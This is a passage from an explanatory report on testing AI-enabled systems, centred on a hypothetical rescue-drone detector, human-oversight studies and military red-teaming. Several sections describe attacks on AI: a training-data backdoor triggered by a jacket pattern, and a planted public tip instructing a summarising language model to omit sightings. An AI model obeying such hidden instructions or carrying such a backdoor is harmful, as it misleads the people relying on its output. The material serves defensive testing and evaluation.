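Testers should also count missed people and false marks separately. A volunteer may accept a false mark, or may stop looking closely at images the detector left unmarked, which does more harm in a mountain search.

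In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians who were wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer 64.3 per cent of the time, and those who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 64.6 per cent of the time. These narrower measures of reliance leave out cases where both started with the same answer, so they isolate what the advice changed. But the physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, whereas a drone crew sees the detector's label at once and may defer to it more.

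Physicians were more likely to follow the AI's advice, right or wrong, when they thought a source displayed beside it supported it. They adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when they thought it had support, and 34 per cent when they didn't. They resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time when it appeared to have support, compared with 92 per cent when it didn't. The figures for wrong advice come from just 48 decisions, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who adds explanations to a display should test them with wrong answers as well as right ones.

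Time pressure may also do harm that does not show up in a count of errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in about 7 per cent of cases. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the experts' mistakes were larger when they were rushed. The fall from 80 to 30 per cent in the example above is an assumption, and the service's own crews might show a smaller fall or a different kind of harm.

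### The Oxford trial of medical advice

The gap between a system's score and its users' results can be very large. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

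When given the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent, on average. People using the same models did so in at most 34.5 and 44.2 per cent of cases respectively, which was no better than the control group.

In the conversations, users often left out symptoms, and the models named a relevant condition only about 70 per cent of the time. Even when a model named one, many users left it out of their final answer. A better medical model might do little about either kind of omission by users, but one that asked more questions and gave one clear recommendation might help with both.

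All three models are now old, so the figures probably don't describe current ones. Retesting a newer model's medical knowledge wouldn't show whether the gap has closed, since the old models already scored about 95 per cent on naming conditions. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with users simulated by a language model. The simulated users did better than the real ones and predicted their results poorly, so an evaluator can't use them in place of a trial with real users.

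### The Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had better results with AI Consult, which also used GPT-4o but checked clinicians' notes automatically during the visit. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem, and clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave half its clinicians an AI decision support tool. Physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period of the study, they found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

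These benefits took time to appear. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in *shadow mode*, recording its alerts without displaying them, so Penda could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with an unresolved red alert. At first the share was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so displaying the alerts had changed very little. Penda then coached its clinicians, told them how they compared with their colleagues and made the software more reliable. The share fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the others.

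Some of the obstacles appeared only in live use. By watching clinicians at work, Penda's staff discovered that the tool answered more slowly when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, too late for the advice to help. Neither problem would appear in a test that gave the model finished notes and scored its answers.

The physicians rated what clinicians had written down, and better notes may not mean healthier patients. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

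A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured outcomes for 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio favoured the tool at 0.77, but the 95 per cent interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included no effect. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, so an effect of that size is unlikely, but a smaller benefit remains possible.

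Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice attached to red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent, and the panel considered 71.6 per cent of their decisions about it unjustified. These clinicians seem to have lost more by ignoring good advice than by trusting the AI too much, which is the usual worry.

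Penda added incentives to use the tool in the earlier study but not in this trial, which may partly explain the weaker result. The choice of outcome may also have contributed, since many patients with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician writes. A clinic deciding whether to buy such a tool should count the coaching as part of what Korom and colleagues tested.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

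People had trouble supervising automated systems long before language models. Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen on board (The Register, 2004). Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that another US fighter bombed a Patriot radar after the system mistakenly tracked the plane.

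Investigators and scholars have emphasised different causes. A British minister's report on the Tornado cited a failure of the aircraft's identification system, and inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot system had too much autonomy and that combat identification had performed poorly, according to SpaceNews. Fox News reports that the identification problems were well known before the war but had not been corrected.

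*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, describes a separate Army Research Laboratory inquiry, requested by a general who was concerned about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Ding (2024) examined the Patriot losses as one of four cases of military software failure. He argues that the choices of procurement officials and contractors during development were central, though he does not deny that operators made mistakes.

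These explanations are compatible. A crew trained on missiles could too readily believe a display that labels an aircraft as a missile, especially if the aircraft's identification signal has failed. The mix of traffic also matters. If a system wrongly classifies one friendly aircraft in 10,000 as a threat, an exercise with 50 friendly flights would probably produce no such error, and the testers would learn nothing about how crews respond to one. In a war with 20,000 friendly flights, crews would face about two such errors.

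To find out how crews respond to the error, testers would have to introduce it in a simulator, with many friendly aircraft in the air, a failed identification signal and little time to decide. They could not learn this from a series of successful shots at missiles.

### Separating operator error from poor design

After an accident, the rescue service should ask whether other qualified people would have done the same as the operator, because it is easy to find something the operator could have done differently. The service can replay the event to 20 other crews with the same display, training and workload, without telling them how it ended. If only one crew makes the same mistake, the service should look at what was unusual about the original crew, such as a missed training session or a sleepless night. If 14 do, blaming the original crew makes little sense.

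The service can then look for a remedy by changing the display and the training separately. Suppose crews catch these errors at the following rates:

| | Current training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Current display | 30% | 35% |
| New display | 70% | 75% |

The new display raises the rate by 40 points and the longer training by only 5, so the display was the main problem. If the figures were reversed, the main problem would be training, and the service would be responsible rather than its crews, because it decides how much training they get. The Patriot operators likewise didn't choose to spend 12 years training mainly against missiles.

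Some design faults are visible without a trial. If an image arrives after the drone has turned for home, or the screen doesn't show that the detector has stopped running, even an alert, well-trained operator will miss the problem.

### When supervision counts as a safeguard

Companies and armed forces often answer doubts about an AI system by promising that a person will supervise it. This is a claim about the person and the system together, and it needs its own evidence. Richard and colleagues list what an effective supervisor needs, including an understanding of what the system is doing and of its limits, the authority to intervene, and enough time to act before harm occurs. The supervisor must also have a manageable number of things to watch. Waymo's remote staff had the authority to help its cars during the San Francisco power cut but fell behind when requests surged.

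A simple calculation can rule out some arrangements before any trial. Suppose an AI makes a recommendation every 10 seconds and a proper check takes 20. One officer can check only half the recommendations. If a proper check catches 80 per cent of errors and the officer approves the other recommendations unread, the officer will catch at most 40 per cent of all errors. A second officer would help only if the two divide the work, because if both check the same half, the other half still goes unread.

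Approval rates alone don't show how many of the AI's errors an officer catches. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time and the officer approves 99 per cent of its recommendations, the officer could be catching half of the errors or none, depending on whether the rejected recommendations were wrong. Richard and colleagues warn that approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, and they recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. Planting errors in exercises would then show whether the officer is still checking.

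DoD requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and whether they can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance range. Testing predictions outside that range is important because practice with a reliable system gives people few chances to see it fail. The DoD manual doesn't set a minimum share of errors that operators must catch, so each programme has to decide how much protection its operators need to provide.

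The service should count only the catch rate its crews achieve at the highest load its claim covers. In the example, that rate is 30 per cent, although the same crews catch 80 per cent on a quiet day. If the service has never measured the rate at high load, it should assume that crews catch nothing. The detector would then have to be good enough without them, or the service would have to reduce the load, for instance by assigning one volunteer solely to check images.

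## Testing against an opponent who adapts

An opponent, unlike bad weather, can seek out the condition in which a system does worst, so results against an opponent need a different summary from results in bad weather.

Suppose the police borrow the rescue service's drones to look for fugitives in the mountains. Volunteers play the fugitives and try three countermeasures, each in the same number of searches.

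| Countermeasure | What the fugitive needs | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|
| Moving only at night | Patience | 90% |
| Jamming the radio link | A transmitter | 80% |
| Hiding under camouflage netting | Netting, and time to set it up | 40% |

A fugitive who knows the test results will use netting every time, which holds the police to a 40 per cent success rate. The average of 70 per cent would be a fair forecast if real fugitives picked a countermeasure at random. Combining jamming with netting, or using a countermeasure that nobody tested, might lower the rate further. Apart from sampling error, 40 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the drones' success against an informed fugitive with netting, and the tests don't show how far below it the rate could fall.

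The average and the worst case can favour different systems. Suppose a second drone succeeds in 65, 65 and 60 per cent of searches against the same three countermeasures. Its average is only 63 per cent, but an informed fugitive can't push it below 60. The police should prefer it if they expect fugitives to know about the drones.

Opponents also need time to learn, so a short trial can overstate how well a system works. Suppose a gang tries each of three countermeasures in 10 searches, then keeps to the one that worked best, against which the police succeed 40 per cent of the time. After 30 searches the police have succeeded 21 times, or 70 per cent. After 100 they have succeeded 49 times, and their overall rate is still falling towards 40 per cent.

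The police can make themselves harder to predict. Suppose they have an ordinary camera and a thermal one, and a fugitive can prepare for only one.

| | Fugitive prepares for ordinary camera | Fugitive prepares for thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| Police use ordinary camera | 40% | 90% |
| Police use thermal camera | 80% | 30% |

If the police always use the ordinary camera, the fugitive can limit their success rate to 40 per cent. If they choose the camera by coin toss before each search, they succeed 60 per cent of the time whatever the fugitive does. This works only if the fugitive has to prepare before finding out which camera is in use.

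Finding the worst case takes more trials than testers might expect. If the true success rate against each of the three countermeasures were 70 per cent and the testers ran 10 searches with each, the lowest score would average about 58 per cent by chance. Once the testers have identified the most damaging countermeasure, they should run new searches against it and report those results separately.

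### Specifying the opponent

The worst case depends on what the opponent can do. Someone who fled an hour ago has neither a transmitter nor netting, so the relevant figure in the first table is 90 per cent. For a fugitive with only a transmitter, it is 80 per cent. The report of a fair adversarial test therefore describes the opponent as carefully as the report of a weather test describes the fog.

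| | What the testers have to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What the opponent knows about the system and its past failures | The make of drone, but not the search pattern |
| Access | Whether they can obtain a copy, question the model or reach its data | They can buy the same drone but can't reach police computers |
| Budget | Money, people and equipment | Two people and $1,000 |
| Time | How long they have to prepare, and to act | A week beforehand, six hours on the hillside |
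| Freedom | Whether they may change tactics after seeing a result | After every search |

A test can be too easy or too hard for the drones. If the people playing the fugitives know nothing about the drones, a good result may only reflect their ignorance. If they can inspect every number inside the model, they may find an attack that no real fugitive could carry out. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their study for the US Air Force, found that existing research on attacking AI considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model. It judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against a system with ordinary military protections.

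But it also warns that an attack developed on one model sometimes works on another. An opponent who can't reach the police detector could practise on a similar one that anybody can download. The testers can find out how much this matters by giving their mock fugitives such a detector and seeing whether practising on it helps them hide from the police one.

The result also depends on which side adapts last. Suppose the volunteers beat the drones with netting, the manufacturer retrains the detector on images of netting, and the drones then find 85 per cent of people who use the same netting. That score measures only how well the detector handles a tactic it was retrained to counter. The National Academies found that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against novel ones, so the volunteers should have a chance to respond to the retrained detector before anyone reports a final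 result.

Such a fix may also make the detector worse at finding people who aren't hiding. The National Academies observe that ordinary performance often seems to fall as a model becomes more resistant to attack. Suppose retraining raises the share of fugitives found under new netting from 40 to 60 per cent, but lowers the share of lost walkers found from 90 to 85 per cent. In a year with 990 lost walkers and 10 fugitives who use netting, the retrained detector would find two more fugitives and miss about 50 more walkers. The rescue service would do better to keep the old version for its own searches.

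### Signals, sensors, data and text

An opponent can interfere with a radio signal by *jamming*, which drowns it in noise, or *spoofing*, which replaces it with a false one. Jamming differs from an accidental loss of the link mainly in its timing. If the link is down for a random tenth of a search, the crew loses about a tenth of its live marks, but a jammer who can see the drone may be able to block the one mark that matters by transmitting for only a tenth of the search. Spoofing can be worse because the crew may not notice it. A false position signal could send a ground team into the wrong valley.

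Opponents can also deceive a sensor without touching the system, by hiding a real object, building a decoy or changing an object's appearance. In a demonstration that the National Academies cite, researchers altered stop signs so that an image classifier classified them as speed limit signs. Decoys make false marks a bigger problem, because a fugitive who puts out ten decoys can keep the ground teams busy even if the detector also finds the fugitive.

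Corrupted data are harder to test for. An opponent who can tamper with training images may create a *backdoor*, so that the model behaves normally until an image contains a particular trigger, such as a certain pattern on a jacket. Ten thousand test images would not reveal the backdoor if none of them contained the trigger. The National Academies consider testing every possible trigger intractable. They recommend restricting access to the data and running a monitor for poor performance in use. Testers can then make a model fail through a simulated backdoor and check that the monitor detects the failure. If it does, that is evidence that the monitor works, but the real model could still contain a backdoor. The monitor may also miss a trigger that affects only a single image.

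A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, so it may obey an instruction that somebody has hidden in a document. For example, if the police use a model to summarise tips from the public, a fugitive's friend could send in a tip that tells it to leave out sightings in one valley. Testers can plant such tips among genuine ones and count how often the summary omits sightings in that valley. They should also count how often the model discards honest tips, because a model that discards everything suspicious would do well on the first measure.

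A high rate of resistance can be misleading if the opponent can keep trying. If each hostile tip has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, someone who sends 100 has a 63 per cent chance that at least one will work. A test report should state how many attempts the opponent could make, and whether anything would alert the police after the first few.

An opponent may have an easier option than any of these methods. For example, one who can log in to the police computer and delete the marks doesn't need to fool the detector. The National Academies warn that ordinary software flaws, insiders and insecure networks frequently outweigh the threats specific to AI.

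### The Alaska drone trial

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit spent four days testing attack drones under jamming on a dirt range near Fort Wainwright in Alaska. The trial was part of Artemis, a project to find cheap, long-range drones that can strike targets despite interference. According to Defense News, which sent a reporter, the unit wanted to know whether the drones could find, track and hit a target with some accuracy when they lost their normal navigation and communication signals.

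Two American companies took part. AV, formerly AeroVironment, brought the Red Dragon, which launches from a rail and can navigate without satellites. Dragoon brought the Sender, which takes off vertically. On the second day, the Red Dragon repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed and eventually crashed into a hill. In another run, the Sender flew past its target and caught fire on impact. Neither did well under jamming, although by the end of the trial both had made impacts and were getting closer to their targets.

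Trent Emeneker, who leads several of the unit's autonomy projects, told reporters the results were not what he had hoped for. He wouldn't say why the drones had failed until someone had analysed the data, because jamming and software bugs can interact. That caution was sensible, since a drone that misses while someone is jamming it might have missed anyway.

Alternating runs with the jammer on and off would help separate the causes. Suppose a drone hits in 8 of 10 runs without jamming and in 3 of 10 with it. If jamming made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so even 20 runs would leave some doubt. Twenty runs with an expensive missile would cost a great deal, but Artemis drones are meant to be cheap enough to be expendable.

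Defense News doesn't give the number of runs, the hit rates or the strength of the jamming. It also doesn't say whether the jammer operators could change their methods as the drones improved. If they couldn't, the companies may have spent four days learning to cope with one pattern of interference. The improvement would be real, but an opponent might undo it by changing the pattern.

Artemis's two other contractors, both Ukrainian firms working with American software companies, were flying their drones in operations in Ukraine. One had already met the project's test requirements. The other was rebuilding after a Russian attack destroyed its production facilities. Their drones face an opponent who adapts, so success there is valuable evidence. That success doesn't prove that the Ukrainian drones are better than those in Alaska, because the two pairs may have faced very different jamming.

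A company that meets its Artemis requirements receives a memo that lets any office in the department move quickly to a production contract. An office relying on the memo will probably not have watched the trial, so it needs to know what kind of opponent the requirements were based on.

### Operational red teams

A *red team* plays the opponent. Many red teams attack a model on a computer, using a fixed collection of images. The National Academies found such collections inadequate for simulating attacks in operations, and added that nobody understood well how attacks affect people and AI working together. An *operational* red team attacks the whole system while its usual crew is using it. It may find that the detector ignores a decoy but a tired volunteer sends a ground team to it, or that the crew spots a false position at once because the map looks wrong.

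The National Academies asked the Air Force to study two kinds of opponent separately. The first never breaks into a computer, and uses camouflage and concealment to mislead the model or spoil the data that will train the next one. The second breaks in and can then use a much wider range of attacks. Studying them separately helps a buyer decide what to fix. If only the second opponent succeeds, better computer security may be worth more than a better model.

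DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called SABER that aims to build an operational red team for AI on the battlefield. Such a team could also carry out the attacks on AI that the Department of Defense requires in live-fire tests. A red team can't always publish its methods, because they would help a real opponent. It can usually publish which opponent it played, how many attempts it made, how many succeeded and how long the first success took. Without those details, readers can't tell how thoroughly a system that "survived red-teaming" was tested.

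### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing and related measures to provide "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while semi-autonomous ones engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover unarmed drones, including the rescue service's.

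The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as possible causes of a *failure*, so a developer can't leave a failed run out of the count just because interference caused it. It also states that minimising failures doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. A weapon that doesn't fire whenever it detects interference might never hit the wrong thing, but an opponent could disable it with a cheap transmitter.

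Most autonomous weapons that select people as targets need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. These officials must verify that the tests assess performance under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures it is likely to meet differ substantially from those in the earlier approval, so old evidence can become outdated. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the general requirement for realistic testing still applies.

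In 2012 the Department of Defense required measures that would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected against adaptive adversaries. The wording was later changed to "provide sufficient confidence", which Paul Scharre, writing for the think tank CNAS (2023), called a softer requirement. It is softer, but also closer to what testing can achieve, since no programme could try every countermeasure. However, the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient or who decides which countermeasures are practicable, so a programme could choose weak ones and claim to have complied. A written specification of the opponent would at least let a reviewer see that choice and object to it.

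The 2023 text may soon be replaced. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the Pentagon was given 90 days, which would have ended on 3 September if counted from the signing. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so anyone who relies on the phrase about adaptive adversaries should check that it is still in force. Congress may also write some of the rules into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence bill would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

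### What a finite exercise can establish

A red team that tries for a month and fails has not shown that nobody could succeed, because another team might have a better idea or more time. When no attack has succeeded, the usual statistical upper bound on the success rate doesn't help, because it assumes random trials, and the next opponent will not choose at random from the attacks the team tried.

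Mathematical proof can fill a small part of this gap. For some models, researchers can prove that no change smaller than a stated size will alter the model's answer for an image. But these proofs don't cover camouflage netting, which changes far more of the image than they allow.

It is much easier to show that a system is inadequate. Suppose the police require 80 per cent success against fugitives with netting, and the drones succeed in only 4 of 10 searches. If the true rate were 80 per cent, a result this bad would occur less than 1 time in 100. Ten searches are therefore enough to reject the drones for that purpose, even if the police don't know what other countermeasures exist.

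A red team can also estimate how much time and money it takes to defeat a system. Suppose a team beats one detector in two days with $200 of materials, and a similarly skilled team needs three months and $50,000 to beat another. Both detectors can be beaten, but the police could reasonably use the second against people who run on impulse, while still sending officers on foot to places where a well-prepared gang might hide.

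Finding an attack may cost far more than repeating it. If the three months of work produce a pattern that anyone can print on a sheet, the next fugitive needs only the sheet. The red team should report both costs, and the police should assume that the lower one applies once the method leaks. The police also have to compare that cost with what the opponent stands to gain, because someone carrying $5 million in drugs might spend $50,000 to avoid a drone, while someone facing a fine won't.

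Using two red teams gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses each has missed. Suppose they work separately, the first finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 80 per cent of all weaknesses. Its 12 findings would then imply a total of about 15, of which the two teams together have found 14. If only 2 appeared on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 60, with 40 still to find.

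Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake, and it assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Some weaknesses are easier to find than others, and both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. A small overlap is a clear warning that many weaknesses remain to be found, but a large one may mean only that the teams think alike.

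## Mapping where the system may and may not be used

A crew parked below a foggy hillside has a few minutes to decide whether to launch the detector, which is too little time to read a test record. The rescue service therefore condenses its test results into a *map of permitted use*, a chart that marks each set of conditions as "use", "use with restrictions", "do not use" or "untested". The service needs a threshold before it can reach any of these verdicts.

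### Setting the threshold

The service wants the detector to mark at least 80 per cent of visible people. A figure like that should be based on the harm done when the detector misses someone and on what the crews would do without it.

Suppose crews who study the images by eye cover three quarters of the search area in a day and mark 90 per cent of the visible people there. With the detector they cover all of it. Out of 1,000 lost people, the crews working by eye fail to reach 250 that day and overlook 75. Overlooking someone is worse than not reaching them, because the service won't search that ground again. If the service counts one point of harm for each person it didn't reach and two for each person it overlooked, searching by eye gives a total of $250 + 2 \times 75 = 400$ points. A detector that covers everything gives the same total when it overlooks 200 people, which means it marks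 80 per cent of them.

The threshold would rise to 86 per cent if overlooking someone were four times as bad as not reaching them, and fall to about 68 per cent if the two were equally bad. It depends just as much on what crews would do without the detector. If they can see nothing by eye at night and would otherwise wait until morning, all 1,000 people go unreached without the detector, and one that marks only half of them breaks even. The service could reasonably set a separate threshold for each condition, but it keeps 80 per cent throughout so that crews have a single standard to remember.

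These calculations do not use the detector's own score. The service should write down the threshold before it sees the results, because a manager who already knew that the estimate for the foggy valley was 76.5 per cent could easily find reasons for a threshold of 75. The service can base the limit on false marks on the hours that ground teams waste on them.

### The completed map

For each condition the service calculates two one-sided 95 per cent bounds on the true detection rate. If the lower bound is above 80 per cent, the trials have shown the detector adequate. If the upper bound is below 80 per cent, they have shown it inadequate. If 80 per cent lies between the bounds, the question is undecided.

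| Condition | People marked | Lower bound | Upper bound | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 760 of 800 | 93.5% | 96% | Adequate | Use |
| Dusk | 120 of 150 | 74% | 85% | Undecided | Use with restrictions |
| Fog | 30 of 50 | 47% | 72% | Inadequate | Do not use |
| Smoke | No trials | 0% | 100% | None | Untested |

The detector scored exactly 80 per cent at dusk, which is the pass mark, but its true rate could easily be 75 or 84 per cent, and only more trials can settle whether it is adequate. If the true rate is 85 per cent, about 370 fresh trials would have a four in five chance of showing that the detector is adequate. If it is 82 per cent, the service would need about 2,400 trials for the same chance. The service can run only 100 before the autumn, so the question may stay undecided for some time. Meanwhile, crews may use the detector at dusk alongside their usual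 search by eye, provided they never rule out ground merely because the detector marked nobody there.

More trials in fog would be a waste, because a detector with a true rate of 80 per cent would mark 30 or fewer people out of 50 in only about one in 1,000 such tests. The service has to ban the detector in fog or have it redesigned, perhaps with a thermal camera. A redesigned detector would count as a new system, so fog would become "untested", and the service would have to check that the change hadn't made the detector worse on clear days.

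The service has no evidence on whether the detector works in smoke. Crews shouldn't use it there until somebody has tested it, which in practice keeps it on the ground just as the ban in fog does. The service should still record the two verdicts differently. A manager who saw "not approved" beside both might pay for a redesign to make the detector work in smoke, when two weeks of flights could have shown that it already did.

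### Between the tested points

Real visibility varies continuously rather than falling into four categories. Suppose the detector marks 90 per cent of people when visibility is 2,000 metres and 60 per cent when it is 300, and a crew wants to know how well it will work at 900. A straight line between the two results gives 71 per cent. But fog lowers detection by lowering contrast, and for a camera 60 metres up, the contrast at 900 metres' visibility is much closer to that at 2,000 than to that at 300. A straight line plotted against contrast instead of visibility gives 82 per cent. The same two results therefore support either banning or permitting use, depending on the scale, and the service has to fly the system in 900 metres' visibility to find out which is right.

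It is safer to assume only that thicker fog never helps the detector. If it passes when visibility is 900 metres, it would then also pass in clearer air, and if it fails at 300 metres, it would also fail in thicker fog. Similar assumptions can be false for other conditions. The detector might work with the sun high and again after sunset, but fail in between, when the low sun shines straight into the lens.

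How the service divides the conditions can also change a verdict. Suppose again that 40 of the 50 fog trials took place in thin fog, where the detector marked 28 people. The upper bound for thin fog alone is about 82 per cent, so thin fog would be undecided rather than banned. If the service has a physical reason to separate thin fog from dense fog, it can do so and fly more trials in thin fog. It shouldn't try one division after another until a condition passes.

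Conditions also occur together, and the original trials included only three of the 18 combinations of light, air and radio link. The other 15 start as "untested". The service can fill in some of these by reasoning from the combinations it has tested, though extending a ban this way is safer than extending a permission. If the detector fails in daytime fog, there is little reason to expect it to do better in fog at dusk. But if it later passed on clear nights and in daytime smoke, that wouldn't justify using it in smoke at night, when the smoke reflects light from the drone's own lamp.

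### Judging many cells at once

Each cell has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so the chance of at least one lucky pass across 18 borderline cells can reach about 60 per cent.

Much more than 5 per cent of the cells marked "use" on the finished map can be wrong. For example, a map might have 100 cells, 80 with a true success rate of 80 per cent, the highest rate that should still fail, and 20 with a true rate of 90 per cent. If the service runs 14 trials in each cell and passes only the cells with no misses, it will pass on average 3.5 of the 80 bad cells and 4.6 of the 20 good ones. More than two in five of the cells marked "use" would then be wrong.

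A simple correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of cells. With 18 cells, the lower bound for clear days falls to about 92 per cent and the upper bound for fog rises to about 78, so neither verdict changes. A new cell now needs 27 trials without a miss to pass, instead of 14. Whether the extra trials are worthwhile depends on the harm a wrong permission could do. The service can tolerate an occasional one if it spoils a few searches before someone notices, but it should run the extra trials at least in any cell where a wrong permission could lose forty people in one wildfire.

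### Margins, and conditions that crews misjudge

Suppose further flights show that the detector is adequate down to a visibility of 900 metres. A rule allowing launches at 900 metres would be too generous, because crews can't judge visibility exactly and fog can thicken during a flight. If crews may overestimate visibility by a quarter, an estimate of 1,500 metres could mean 1,200. If fog can then reduce visibility by another 300 metres before they next check, it could fall to 900. The launch limit should therefore be an estimated 1,500 metres. This margin also rules out searches between 900 and 1,500 metres in which the detector would have worked.

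A margin doesn't help if crews confuse one condition with another. Say the detector marks 90 per cent of people in mist and 30 per cent in dense fog, and the map allows mist and bans dense fog. If one flight in five that crews log as "mist" is really in dense fog, the rate on those flights is

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.78,$$

which is below the threshold. Mist passes and "what crews call mist" fails, and the crews will be following the second. The service should group its trials by what a crew at the roadside would have called the weather, as well as by what the instruments recorded.

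Some conditions, such as a slightly worn lens or a processor about to overheat, are impossible for anyone on the hillside to recognise. The drone may be able to measure these itself. If it can't, the service has to widen the ban so that it depends on something people can check, for example by grounding any drone that has flown 100 hours since its last lens check.

### Wording a restriction

"Use with caution in poor visibility" restricts nothing, because every crew will believe it was cautious. A usable restriction names something the crew can check, when to check it, what to do instead, and what becomes of the work already done:

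> By day, choose a landmark on the map at least 1,500 metres away. If you can't see it, search by eye. Look again every ten minutes. If you have lost sight of it, switch the detector off and list everything flown since the last check as unsearched. Do not use the detector in smoke of any thickness.

The last part of the fog rule is easy to forget. Without it, a crew might stop relying on the detector when fog closes in but leave the areas searched poorly in the previous ten minutes listed as finished.

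The restriction then has to reach people who will never see the trials. DoD requires test strategies for its AI systems to include *model cards*, short documents that describe a model's performance in various conditions, its intended use and its limits. The detector's card would include the map and the number of trials behind each verdict. Buyers and evaluators read such cards, but volunteers working at four in the morning don't, so crews also need practice. The service could show them 20 photographs of hillsides and count how often they apply the landmark rule correctly.

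Software can enforce some limits more reliably than training can. After sunset, the display could list ground as searched only if a volunteer confirms having looked at the images, and the drone could run only approved versions of the model. DoD wants its testers to support automatic alerts or disengagement for fielded systems, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. But a software limit is only as reliable as the sensor it depends on, and a crew facing a wildfire may have a sound reason to break a rule. If the crew can override a limit by entering a reason, which the software records, the decision stays with the crew and the service can see how often its rules don't suit conditions in the field.

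### What would defeat the argument

The bounds in the map account only for chance variation in the trials. Engineers flew those trials over an open valley in summer, but the crews will fly over forest in autumn. The service justifies applying the trial results to the new conditions in the *assurance case*, the written argument from evidence to claim.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, describe in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* how a military programme might build an assurance case. The top-level claim in the case is that the system, "while operating within its defined scope", will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. The map of permitted use is one way to define that scope. Developers break the claim into smaller ones, decide in advance what evidence each needs and who will review it, and repeat the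 tests and repairs until the people responsible accept the case.

Kapusta and colleagues want one argument to cover safety, security and performance because separate reviews can each pass a system that is unsafe as a whole. In their example, a security team looks for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but nobody asks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. They leave each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should do the reviewing, so two programmes could follow the framework faithfully and accept very different detectors.

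Safety engineers call a fact that would undermine such an argument a *defeater*. Listing defeaters beside each step makes it harder to write a case that includes only supporting evidence. The service's list for clear days might begin like this.

| Step | Support so far | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The drones carry the model that the engineers tested | The drone records the version at every launch | An update since the trials |
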